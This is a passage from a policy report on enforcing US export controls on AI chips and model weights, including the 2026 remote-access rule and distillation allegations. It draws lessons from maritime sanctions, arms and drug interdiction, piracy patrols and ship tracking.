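The control would mainly have affected lawful transfers, because thieves do not apply for export licences. For example, it would have stopped an American developer from placing its weights in a poorly guarded data centre abroad. Nobody found out how well it worked, because BIS abandoned it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally removed the control in November 2026.

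King & Spalding notes that the control covered only weights that were not publicly available, so it never applied to openly released models. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them, so there is no particular recipient to license or account to close. Caps and access logs are also useless, because users can run a downloaded copy on a computer with no internet connection. To keep such a model from China, a government would have to stop the developer from publishing it and stop developers in other countries from releasing similar models.

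### Learning from a model's answers

A cap on outgoing data does not prevent distillation, because a rival trains its own model on answers that the developer sells.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from other companies. These are allegations by a competitor with access to its own logs, not court findings. It is also hard to prove from a finished model how much it learned from such exchanges, since text written by Claude is all over the internet and may end up in anyone's training data.

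Counting one customer's questions is a weak test, because sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. To find the group, the developer has to notice that many accounts share a payment method, send similar questions or become active at the same time. It can then close those accounts and require stronger proof of identity from new customers.

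Closing accounts is a weak deterrent if they are cheap to replace. At a hypothetical $20 each, replacing all 24,000 would cost $480,000, much less than training a large model from scratch. The rival also keeps every answer it has already collected. Detecting the accounts quickly therefore matters more than being certain about them, because a developer that closes them after a week loses far fewer answers than one that takes six months.

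### Training on rented chips

According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the commerce secretary in November 2026, citing press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Training models there was not necessarily illegal.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and planned to take the finished model back to China.

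Sending 80 terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 74 days, while flying the drives takes hours and leaves no record on a network. Border checks would probably have achieved little, since the engineers were carrying ordinary drives full of ordinary data. The data centre was much better placed to see what was happening, because its staff knew that one customer had rented 300 servers. But a simple check on that customer could have been misleading, because the Chinese company had, according to the Journal, set up a Malaysian company with local directors to rent the servers.

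### Auditing what a cloud supplies

Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they charge for it. An outside auditor can use the same measurements to check what a cloud company reports. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies can also withdraw access at once. This is a large advantage over selling chips, because a seller cannot recall a server that is already in Shenzhen.

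Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit, and rate it as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 chips, which can supply 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's bills account for 900,000 chip-hours and its maintenance records and idle machines for another 140,000, then 400,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 556 chips running all month. The company may have used them itself or supplied them to a customer it did not record.

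The auditor can compare the totals with the electricity bill, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. This makes it harder to pass off a secret customer's work as idle time. But the audit cannot expose a customer who pays every bill under a false name. To catch that, the auditor would also have to check who owns the customer, who pays and who logs in. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, though they rate the effectiveness of this check as low. The auditor should question a small furniture company that rents 1,000 chips, but may not need to question a software company that rents the same number.

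Customers can also avoid monitoring by splitting their work. Tang and Tran report that members of an expert group thought regulators might have to set the monitoring threshold ten times lower if someone could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments, identities and the timing of work across many accounts, including those of legitimate researchers and start-ups. Some members replied that a well-chosen threshold would still affect few ordinary customers, because the largest training runs use far more computing than most research does. Both points are reasonable, but a threshold high enough to exempt a university could also let a patient evader stay below it.

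### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the United States introduced an export control rule that takes account of who cloud companies' customers are. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chips. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

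BIS also uses total processing performance to limit chip sales to China. "Aggregate" means that BIS adds up the figures for all the chips the customers can access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a figure of 15,832 for an H100, so it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to reach the threshold of 12 million. The threshold is 334 chips for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its newer B300. If the 300 servers in the hard-drive case each held eight H100s, their total would be more than three times the threshold.

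A company renting 757 H100s would get roughly 10^25 operations a year, so it would need about ten years to train a model large enough to fall under the 2025 control on weights. The threshold therefore rules out the largest training runs at a single unlicensed site but leaves plenty of computing power for smaller ones. It does little to stop someone from running a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four eight-chip servers could hold the whole 2-terabyte file.

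BIS anticipated some ways of dividing the work. It counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as one system, even if their only link is digital. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the calculation as covering the access restricted companies receive at a site. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together push a data centre over the threshold. A single customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten cloud companies. If it joined the chips into one system, the sites might count as linked, but each cloud company would see only the chips it rented out.

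### Who has to identify the user

Sellers already had to check their direct customers. Under the new rule, a seller must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale, so sellers have less incentive to ignore warning signs.

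Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to a software company in Singapore, which trains a model for a company in Beijing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS regards the computing as being "for" the company in Beijing if the exporter has reason to know of the arrangement. The data centre may know only about the software company, so it would have to ask that company whom the model is for.

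The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they may face restrictions on future exports. BIS also allowed shipments already on their way to finish under the old rules by 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

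BIS also said that since 2023 companies had needed a licence to export chips to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its rules, and Morrison Foerster calls the new claims about past deployments contestable. The claims could matter a great deal in Johor, where many data centres have Chinese customers and operators may now fear punishment for business they believed was lawful.

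### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires licences for chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers each application individually, including how well the country controls exports and cooperates with enforcement. Holland & Knight also list a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

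In the five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the deliveries to BIS every month. The reports must give the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the date. BIS could use them to start the register of chips that inspections and location checks depend on, although this register would cover the companies BIS trusts most and would need serial numbers to identify individual chips.

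| Arrangement | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company buys H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company brings H100s to Malaysia for its own data centre and serves no restricted companies | No, if the supplier files monthly reports |
| The same American company rents 800 of them to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the use |
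| A German data centre rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the use |
| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Texas | The rule does not cover this |

The rule restricts exports and transfers abroad, which explains the last row. A chip in Texas has not been exported, as National Law Review points out. American authorities can at least demand records from a cloud company in the United States. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide clearer powers over remote access, but it has not become law.

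Chinese companies can also use chips without a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos to show to customers, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may not generate new content, and the data centre may supply the computing only for recommendations. This exception makes sense for an online shop but is hard to police, because a customer could rank videos during the day and train a language model on the same chips at night. The bill would show the same number of chip-hours either way, so an auditor would need some information about the programs the chips ran.

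### Enforcing the rule

Most of the monitoring falls to sellers and data centres. BIS can notify a company by letter that a particular customer or destination requires a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

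BIS could collect complete paperwork and still know little about who is renting the chips. A cloud company that wants to keep a large customer may accept the customer's statement that no Chinese company owns or controls it, and pass that statement on to Nvidia. To test this, BIS could have investigators set up a company in Singapore with hidden Chinese owners and try to rent 800 H100s from a dozen providers. If most of them agreed without asking who owned the company, BIS could not rely on the paperwork. BIS should repeat the test with several smaller orders, since splitting an order is the obvious way to stay under the threshold.

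Help from the host countries would make audits easier. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures are enough to estimate a site's capacity but do not identify its customers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips and can arrange for American officials to check, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. But most chips that Nvidia records as sales to Singapore never go there. The country accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but about 1 per cent of the use of its chips, according to 2025 figures. Even perfect records in Singapore would therefore cover only a small part of those chips.

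### Deterring rentals or moving them

Chinese AI companies tried to secure computing capacity overseas in anticipation of the rule, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). This may gain them little for rentals above the threshold, because existing arrangements also need a licence by February.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The rule may have denied China the computing in the cancelled contracts, but the delayed ones may go ahead as soon as BIS grants a licence. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them overseas. This would fit the threshold well, because a company can answer its users' questions from many small, separate sites more easily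 than it can train one large model across them.

Tang and Tran warned months before the rule that tighter limits on renting could increase smuggling. A company that was content to rent in Johor may now be willing to pay smugglers more for chips inside China. Customers might also turn to data centres that use Chinese chips, or try to rent inside the United States. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating computing for restricted customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but some operators could use this separation to keep each site under 12 million.

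The rule probably deters large, open rentals by companies that want to keep buying Nvidia's chips. Before November, they could serve a Chinese customer at little legal risk, but now they could lose their supply. The rule is much less likely to deter a company that hides its customers, or a Chinese developer that can divide its work.

### Objections from companies and governments

Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to Gizmodo reporting cited by The Tech Portal. If Chinese developers cannot rent American chips, they have more reason to invest in Chinese ones. This is a real drawback, though Tang and Tran observe that Beijing was already pushing its companies towards domestic chips. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia now says it will apply the rule worldwide.

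More immediately, the law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would clearly have given it power over cloud services, but then acted without it. If a court shared WilmerHale's doubts, BIS might lose its control over what data centres do with chips they already own, while the licences for shipments to the five countries would have a stronger legal basis. WilmerHale also calls the threshold notably low, since the 2025 rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

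Cloud companies in Southeast Asia complain more about the wait for a licence than about the principle of requiring one. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Lenders may hold back their money until they know when the chips will arrive. American cloud companies do not need a licence for shipments to the five countries, so local customers who cannot wait may rent from them instead. Local companies have grounds to call this unfair, even though BIS can punish an American owner more easily.

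The governments have been more conciliatory. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies that use it to evade other countries' laws. Malaysia's second finance minister said his country would comply. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* adds that, in the bank CIMB's worst case, the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. That case assumes data centres suffer six months of disruption and postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. A loss of that size would be bearable, which may explain why Malaysia is negotiating over the details rather than refusing to cooperate.

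## Patrols and boardings at sea against sanctions evasion, arms and drugs

Navies and coastguards have spent decades looking for tankers carrying fuel to North Korea, dhows carrying missiles to Yemen, speedboats carrying cocaine and the skiffs of Somali pirates. Some of these campaigns left records of how the smugglers responded, but few such records exist for the chip trade.

A patrol often has no right to stop a suspicious ship. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and a foreign warship normally needs that country's consent to search it. The main exceptions are pirate ships and ships without a nationality. A government has more power to stop and search ships in its own waters, and the most in its own ports.

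| Target | When a foreign warship may board on the high seas | What the patrol has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for North Korea | With the flag state's consent | A tanker that meets a North Korean ship |
| Arms for Yemen | With consent, or if the vessel is stateless, as many dhows are | One dhow among thousands of fishing and trading boats |
| Cocaine | With consent, or if the boat is stateless | A speedboat or a low, half-submerged vessel |
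| Somali pirates | Without consent | Skiffs with ladders and weapons |
| Parts for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | With consent, which some flag states have promised to give quickly | One container on a large cargo ship |

### Fuel for North Korea

In September 2017, the UN Security Council banned ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels. In a fuel transfer, two tankers tie up alongside each other at sea and pump the fuel across through a hose. The North Korean tanker then takes the fuel home, so the foreign one never has to enter a North Korean port. In December 2017, after North Korea tested a long-range missile, the Council limited the country's imports of refined fuel to 500,000 barrels a year.

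The United States, Japan, Australia, Canada and several other countries have sent warships and patrol aircraft to look for these meetings, mainly in the East China Sea. The crews can photograph a transfer but can rarely interrupt it, because they would need North Korea's consent to board the receiving ship. Governments have more power over the foreign tanker, which eventually has to visit a port. In October 2017, the *Lighthouse Winmore*, a tanker registered in Hong Kong, passed about 600 tonnes of refined oil to a North Korean ship. South Korean officers seized the tanker when it returned to the port of Yeosu a month later. By then North Korea had the oil, though it was less than 1 per cent of the yearly cap the Council set that December.

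The United Nations panel of experts, which reported to the Council on how well the sanctions worked, described a "massive increase" in ship-to-ship transfers for 2018 that made the cap ineffective. For 2019, the panel had American images and calculations of tanker deliveries. North Korea would have received almost eight times the annual cap in ten months if every tanker had been full, The Korea Times (2020) reports. Russia and China asked for more conclusive evidence, according to the United Nations report for 2019.

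Their objection had some basis, because a photograph shows that a tanker has arrived but not how much fuel it carries. If the tankers were full, North Korea imported eight times the cap, or 4 million barrels. That is close to the 4.5 million that the US government thought it had imported in 2016, before the cap, and would mean that the sanctions and patrols together had achieved almost nothing. If the tankers were only a third full, the total was about 1.3 million barrels, which is far above the cap but less than a third of the 2016 level. The photographs alone therefore can't show whether the policy failed or was fairly effective. Fuel prices in North Korean markets could help show which, much as chip prices in China could help show whether export controls are working.

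North Korea also changed its methods. Foreign tankers had been delivering some fuel directly to its ports, but those visits stopped in 2021, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*. Transfers at sea continued. Surveillance may have scared off some foreign shipowners, who can lose their insurance and access to ports, but North Korea had also closed its borders because of COVID-19. It later bought more ships of its own. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* reports that the UN panel found nearly 800,000 barrels had reached the port of Nampo in eight months. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports that 55 countries counted at least 87 deliveries, totaling up to 1.5 million barrels, from the start of 2023 to mid-September.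 China and Russia disputed that count too.

The Maritime Executive reports that in March 2024, North Korean tankers sailed directly to a Russian port to load. Patrols therefore had no ship-to-ship transfer to look for. Russia, as the supplier, could also veto any new sanctions, and that same month it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel. *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels* (Holland, 2024) reports that on the first day after the panel closed, an American official said Russian deliveries had already pushed North Korea's oil imports above the annual cap.

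Eleven countries then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to continue the panel's work. It can publish evidence but cannot order anyone to inspect a ship. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), notes that the UN panel had found violations of the cap every year since 2018. It also cites an analysis by the BBC and the Open Source Centre, a research group, which counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October 2024 and estimated their cargo at more than a million barrels. The UN's tally, which includes only the deliveries that governments choose to report, reached about 60 per cent of the cap for the year, wrongly suggesting that North Korea was obeying the limit.

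### Declared cargo for Yemen

In April 2015, the Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis, the movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its Red Sea coast. A Saudi-led coalition was already fighting the Houthis and stopping ships bound for Houthi-held ports. Yemen imports most of its food, and shipping companies had become reluctant to sail there. The UN created the Verification and Inspection Mechanism for Yemen at the Yemeni government's request, and it started work in Djibouti in May 2016.

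A company that wants to send a commercial ship to the port of Hodeidah submits the cargo documents to the mechanism. The staff check them, inspect the ship if something looks wrong, and issue a clearance. The system does not cover ships of 100 tonnes or less, or cargo landed on a beach or brought overland.

Arms reached the Houthis by those other routes. In May 2021, the cruiser USS *Monterey* found thousands of rifles, machine guns and missiles on a stateless dhow in the Arabian Sea. In January 2024, American special forces took Iranian missile parts from another dhow near Somalia, and two of them drowned during the boarding. In July 2025, forces allied with the Yemeni government seized a shipment of about 750 tonnes of Iranian weapons. Nobody knows what share of the arms these seizures represent. The Houthis' long campaign of missile and drone attacks on merchant ships, which began in November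 2023, suggests that many weapons got through.

The mechanism could inspect every declared cargo perfectly without affecting this trade, just as a chip inspector who visits only licensed addresses can miss servers sent elsewhere. The mechanism was still worth having, because its main purpose was to keep food and fuel moving. A clearance gave shipowners and insurers some confidence that a voyage to Hodeidah was lawful. It did less to convince the coalition, which ran its own checks and held some fuel ships for weeks after the UN cleared them. How much the mechanism increased imports is hard to measure, because the fighting, the coalition's delays and the collapse of Yemen's currency also affected them.

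### How much risk drug smugglers accept

Robert Anthony, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre that works mainly for the Pentagon, published a model in 2004 of how likely interception must be before drug smugglers stop. He started from 1989 interviews with 112 prisoners convicted of drug offences, most of them in federal prisons. A research team had asked them what chance of capture would make them give up smuggling: one in ten, one in five, two in five, four in five or certainty. The team asked the same about conviction and imprisonment. The prisoners answered once for themselves and once for a former associate who was still free.

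Anthony found that a simple curve fitted most of the answers. If P is the probability of interception, the share of smugglers still willing to carry on is

W = 1 when P is at or below a threshold P₀

W = (P₀ / P)^1.03 when P is above it

Smugglers ignore a risk below the threshold, but many give up quickly once the risk exceeds it. Because the exponent is almost 1, doubling the risk above the threshold roughly halves the number willing to smuggle. The threshold is 2.1 per cent for prisoners who imagined going back to prison themselves and 7.8 per cent for associates who risked only capture. The table compares the curve with two sets of answers.

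| Probability | Prisoners willing to risk prison: answers | Curve | Associates willing to risk capture: answers | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 20% | 77% | 77% |
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 10% | 46% | 38% |
| 2 in 5 | 5% | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| 4 in 5 | 3% | 2% | 15% | 9% |

The curve also implies that seizures stay almost constant at any risk of capture above the threshold. With 1,000 intended trips and a threshold of 5 per cent, patrols would catch about 50 boats whether the risk was 5, 10 or 20 per cent, but the number getting through would fall from 950 to 450 and then to 200.

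Anthony then compared the curve with real operations. In 1995, Peru's air force, with American help, began forcing or shooting down planes that carried cocaine base to Colombia. In the first nine months, it intercepted 14 per cent of the flights, and traffic fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Pilots had earned about $20,000 for an unopposed flight. Once they thought the chance of a deadly interception was more than a few per cent, few would fly even for $2 million.

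The US Coast Guard concentrated ships around Puerto Rico for 90 days from October 1996 in Operation Frontier Shield. The crews boarded 648 vessels, seized seven, arrested 19 people and found 6 tonnes of cocaine. The share of smuggled drugs that authorities seized in the area rose from 10–15 per cent to nearly 30 per cent. The eastern Caribbean's share of drug traffic fell from 38 to 23 per cent and kept falling after the operation.

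From these cases, Anthony estimated a threshold of about 1.2 per cent when smugglers risk death, 2 to 5 per cent when they risk prison, and 5 to 13 per cent when they stand to lose the drugs and the boat and may go to prison. These figures are encouraging for small patrol forces. They are much lower than the 20 per cent that the break-even formula gives for a moderate penalty, perhaps because the formula counts only money and a smuggler on a boat also risks his freedom.

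### Objections to the threshold

Anthony extrapolated the thresholds from prisoners' answers in the interviews. The lowest risk that the interviewers offered was one in ten, and all the thresholds are below that. The operations give some support for low thresholds, but there were only a few of them, and he had to estimate both the risk and the amount of traffic. He also left out one of the six sets of answers because it did not fit the pattern, although moving six responses would have made it fit.

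Prisoners' answers may also be a poor guide to how people who are still free behave. Several prisoners told the interviewers that they had underestimated the risk before their arrest. Anthony therefore put weight on the answers about associates, but those answers were guesses about what someone else would do.

Displacement is a bigger problem for a government that wants less smuggling overall. The prisoners said they would change their route or method at about half the risk that would make them quit, so patrols probably push smugglers elsewhere well before they make them quit. Frontier Shield measured the share of traffic in one part of the Caribbean, which falls whether smugglers quit or move to Mexico. Anthony himself wrote that the traffickers learned to avoid the eastern Caribbean.

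The Peruvian case has the same weakness on a larger scale. Coca growing in Peru shrank to about a third of its former level by 1999, but it rose steeply in Colombia over the same years. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) concluded that such shifts greatly reduce the effect of campaigns against coca growers and may cancel it. It also found no reliable measure of how much drug enforcement deters.

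Earlier work from the same institute claimed that interdiction raised cocaine prices by at least 60 per cent after 1989. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) did not accept the argument. The prices came from undercover purchases that were not a random sample, and the study did not explain how it chose the "major" operations that it matched with price rises. The largest rise also came at about the time that Colombia destroyed the Medellín cartel. This criticism weakens part of Anthony's case, because he relied on price research by IDA colleagues to rule out other explanations for the effect of air interdiction, but it does not refute his model.

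In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) simulated how traffickers in Central America choose new routes in response to interdiction. They concluded that interdiction is the reason the trade has become so widespread and difficult to eradicate. The simulation depends on assumptions about how traffickers make decisions, but its predictions of where traffickers would move were realistic.

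### Strikes on drug boats

Since September 2025, the US military has tested the effect of an extreme penalty by attacking boats it suspects of carrying drugs. By July 2026 it had struck at least 67 boats and killed more than 200 people. The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* reports that analysts at the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) found no lasting effect on the supply or price of cocaine in the United States. Prices rose in the first two months and then returned to their earlier level.

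The smugglers had adapted by using larger boats, staying close to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire, and flying more cocaine east to Guyana and Suriname. The DEA analysts also allege that traffickers on one Colombian peninsula pay officials to reveal where American ships are, and launch their boats once the ships have left. Smugglers who know where a patrol is can avoid it, just as polluters can time their emissions around an air-quality monitor's published schedule.

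Whether the strikes contradict Anthony's model depends on how many trips smugglers made in those months, which nobody has published. If they made 1,000 trips, each boat had about a 6.7 per cent chance of attack, and by his threshold for deadly force more than four-fifths of smugglers should have stopped. If they made 6,000, the chance was about 1.1 per cent, just below the threshold, and the model would predict no effect. In either case, the penalty was less frightening than it looks because smugglers could take another route.

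Some evidence that critics cite is weaker than the price data. KIOS's *U.S. strikes on alleged drug boats have done little to stop the* (2026) reports that officers at the Mexican border seized 34 per cent more cocaine in the last three months of 2025 than a year earlier. The increase could reflect more smuggling or better searches. Seizures for the whole fiscal year, which were on course to fall by 5.4 per cent, are similarly ambiguous evidence for supporters. In Arizona Daily Star's *Drug cartels adapt to US boat strikes*, Derek Maltz, a former acting head of the DEA, calls the strikes "a big deterrent", but the newspaper also reports that cocaine has stayed at about $60 to $100 a gram. A Pentagon spokesman told The Washington Post that the smugglers' adaptations show that the pressure is working. Detours do cost smugglers money, but a large added cost should have raised the price of cocaine.

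The strikes also made it harder to find boats. Britain, France and the Netherlands stopped sharing intelligence on Caribbean drug smuggling with the United States because they did not want American forces to use it for killings they considered illegal, an analyst at the International Crisis Group told KIOS. Colombia's navy prefers to capture crews alive, partly because captured crews can say who hired them.

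### Somali pirates

Somali pirates attacked merchant ships from small, fast boats, climbed aboard with ladders and held the crews for ransom. From late 2008, the European Union, NATO and an American-led coalition sent warships to the Gulf of Aden, and China, India, Russia and others sent their own. Few patrols have had such wide powers. Any navy may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, and the Security Council also let navies pursue pirates into Somali waters with the Somali government's agreement.

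In 2009, the navies set up a guarded corridor through the Gulf of Aden. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, counted the following attacks by Somali pirates, including failed ones.

| Year | Gulf of Aden | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 117 | 100 | 217 |
| 2010 | 53 | 166 | 219 |
| 2011 | 37 | 200 | 237 |
| 2012 | 13 | 62 | 75 |
| 2013 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

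Between 2009 and 2010, attacks in the guarded gulf fell by more than half, but the total number of attacks barely changed because pirates had started using captured ships as floating bases. This let them attack ships far out in the Indian Ocean, which was too large for the navies to patrol fully. If a warship can help only when its helicopter arrives within half an hour, and the helicopter flies at 200 kilometres an hour, the warship protects a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres. Twenty-five warships would cover less than a tenth of a sea area of 8 million square kilometres.

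Pirate attacks collapsed everywhere after 2011, and it is hard to say why because several things changed at once. Shipping companies had begun to hire armed guards, and several governments that had discouraged the practice now allowed it. In those years, pirates hijacked no ship known to have armed guards on board. Crews also sailed faster, put up razor wire and prepared locked rooms where they could hide. The navies became more aggressive, and in May 2012 EU helicopters destroyed boats on a Somali beach. Authorities in Somalia and elsewhere imprisoned many pirates.

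The timing suggests that patrols alone were not enough, since warships had been there for three years while attacks increased. It does not prove that guards were decisive. Owners were most likely to hire guards for slow ships on dangerous routes, and owners who hired them often took other precautions too. A guard's clear advantage over a patrol is that he travels with the ship, so pirates cannot escape him by moving elsewhere.

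The threat returned in December 2023, when pirates hijacked the cargo ship *Ruen*, which the Indian navy recaptured in March 2024. By the time of the hijacking, many warships had moved to the Red Sea to defend ships against the Houthis, and fewer merchant ships carried guards. The hijacking suggests that patrols and guards had suppressed piracy without ending it, so a government that cut either after several quiet years took a risk.

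### Knowing which ship to stop

In December 2002, Spanish forces lawfully boarded the *So San*, an unflagged cargo ship, in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. No law forbade the sale, so the United States had the ship and its missiles released.

Partly in response, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Participating governments promise to use their existing powers to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and their parts. They can search ships in their own ports, board ships under their own flags, and consider letting other countries board those ships. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or permanent fleet. More than 100 countries have endorsed it. The United States has signed separate agreements with countries that register many of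 the world's merchant ships. Under its agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a suspicious ship if Liberia does not answer their request within two hours.

The best-known seizure associated with the initiative involved very little searching. In 2003, American and British intelligence services were tracking the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology. They learned that a factory in Malaysia had made parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium, and that the parts had gone through Dubai and were on the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya. In October, Germany asked the owner to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officers removed five containers of parts that the shipping papers described as used machinery.

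The ship's owner cooperated, the search took place in a friendly port, and the officers knew what they were looking for. Even so, they missed a container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya several months later. A team searching a whole ship without such intelligence will probably miss much more.

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme, and American officials presented the seizure as a reason. The seizure probably added to the pressure on Libya by showing how much the intelligence services knew. But Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, and it also wanted an end to sanctions. Some officials later said the operation had been under way before the Proliferation Security Initiative existed and would have happened without it.

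### Why servers are harder to intercept

A cargo's value per unit of weight affects how smugglers can move it. The figures below assume fuel at $100 a barrel, a packaged H100 server at $282,000 (the price in Greg Lui's purchase order), and cocaine at American street prices.

| Cargo | Approximate value per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Refined fuel | $0.75 |
| AI server with eight H100 chips | $1,700 |
| Cocaine | $60,000 to $100,000 |

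Fuel is worth so little per kilogram that North Korea has to import it by tanker, so patrols know what kind of ship to look for. An AI server can be flown for a tiny fraction of its price. If navies searched every container ship between Malaysia and China, a smuggler could book space on a cargo plane the same day. Peru could threaten to shoot down small planes that flew at odd hours from jungle airstrips. But smuggled servers can travel among ordinary electronics on scheduled flights, which no government will shoot at, so officers have to find them before the plane leaves.

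Cocaine is easier to hide than a server, but finding it is proof enough because it is illegal almost everywhere. With a server, an officer still has to show that the papers are false or that the shipment needed a permit, and if the server is on a ship at sea, the officer would also need the flag state's consent. The Proliferation Security Initiative would help little, because it covers weapons and their parts, and most governments do not regard an AI server as either.

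The effect of patrols also depends on how easily smugglers can move. *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea* found a "constrained diversion effect": when the Libyan coastguard intercepted more boats, fewer people tried to cross, and only some of them switched to the western route. Chip resellers can switch routes more easily, since they only have to change a delivery address rather than reach another country's coast.

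China's position is the most important difference. Every UN member has a legal duty to enforce the fuel cap on North Korea, though Russia ignored it. The limits on AI chips are mainly American rules that China has no duty to enforce. China would not let a foreign navy search a Chinese ship for Nvidia servers. Once a server reaches a Chinese port or airport, foreign authorities can't seize it, just as they couldn't seize the *So San*'s missiles once Yemen had claimed them. Officers therefore have to stop servers in places such as Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, where the authorities can open a crate without anyone else's consent. The *BBC China* case suggests that a warehouse worker who could supply a container or air waybill number would help them more than another patrol ship.

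## Ship tracking and surveillance of fishing, oil pollution and undersea cables

Most large ships broadcast their position every few seconds, so anyone with the right receiver can follow them without sending out a patrol. This is the closest working parallel to a chip that reports its location. Ships have done this for about twenty years, long enough for researchers to learn how crews behave when they know others can follow them.

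### Three ways to follow a ship

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. An international convention requires it on ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail between countries, though many fishing boats are exempt. Nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites pick up the signals. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, so it does not verify what a ship reports. Its messages carry no cryptographic signature, and a crew can switch the transponder off, enter another ship's identity or feed it a false position.

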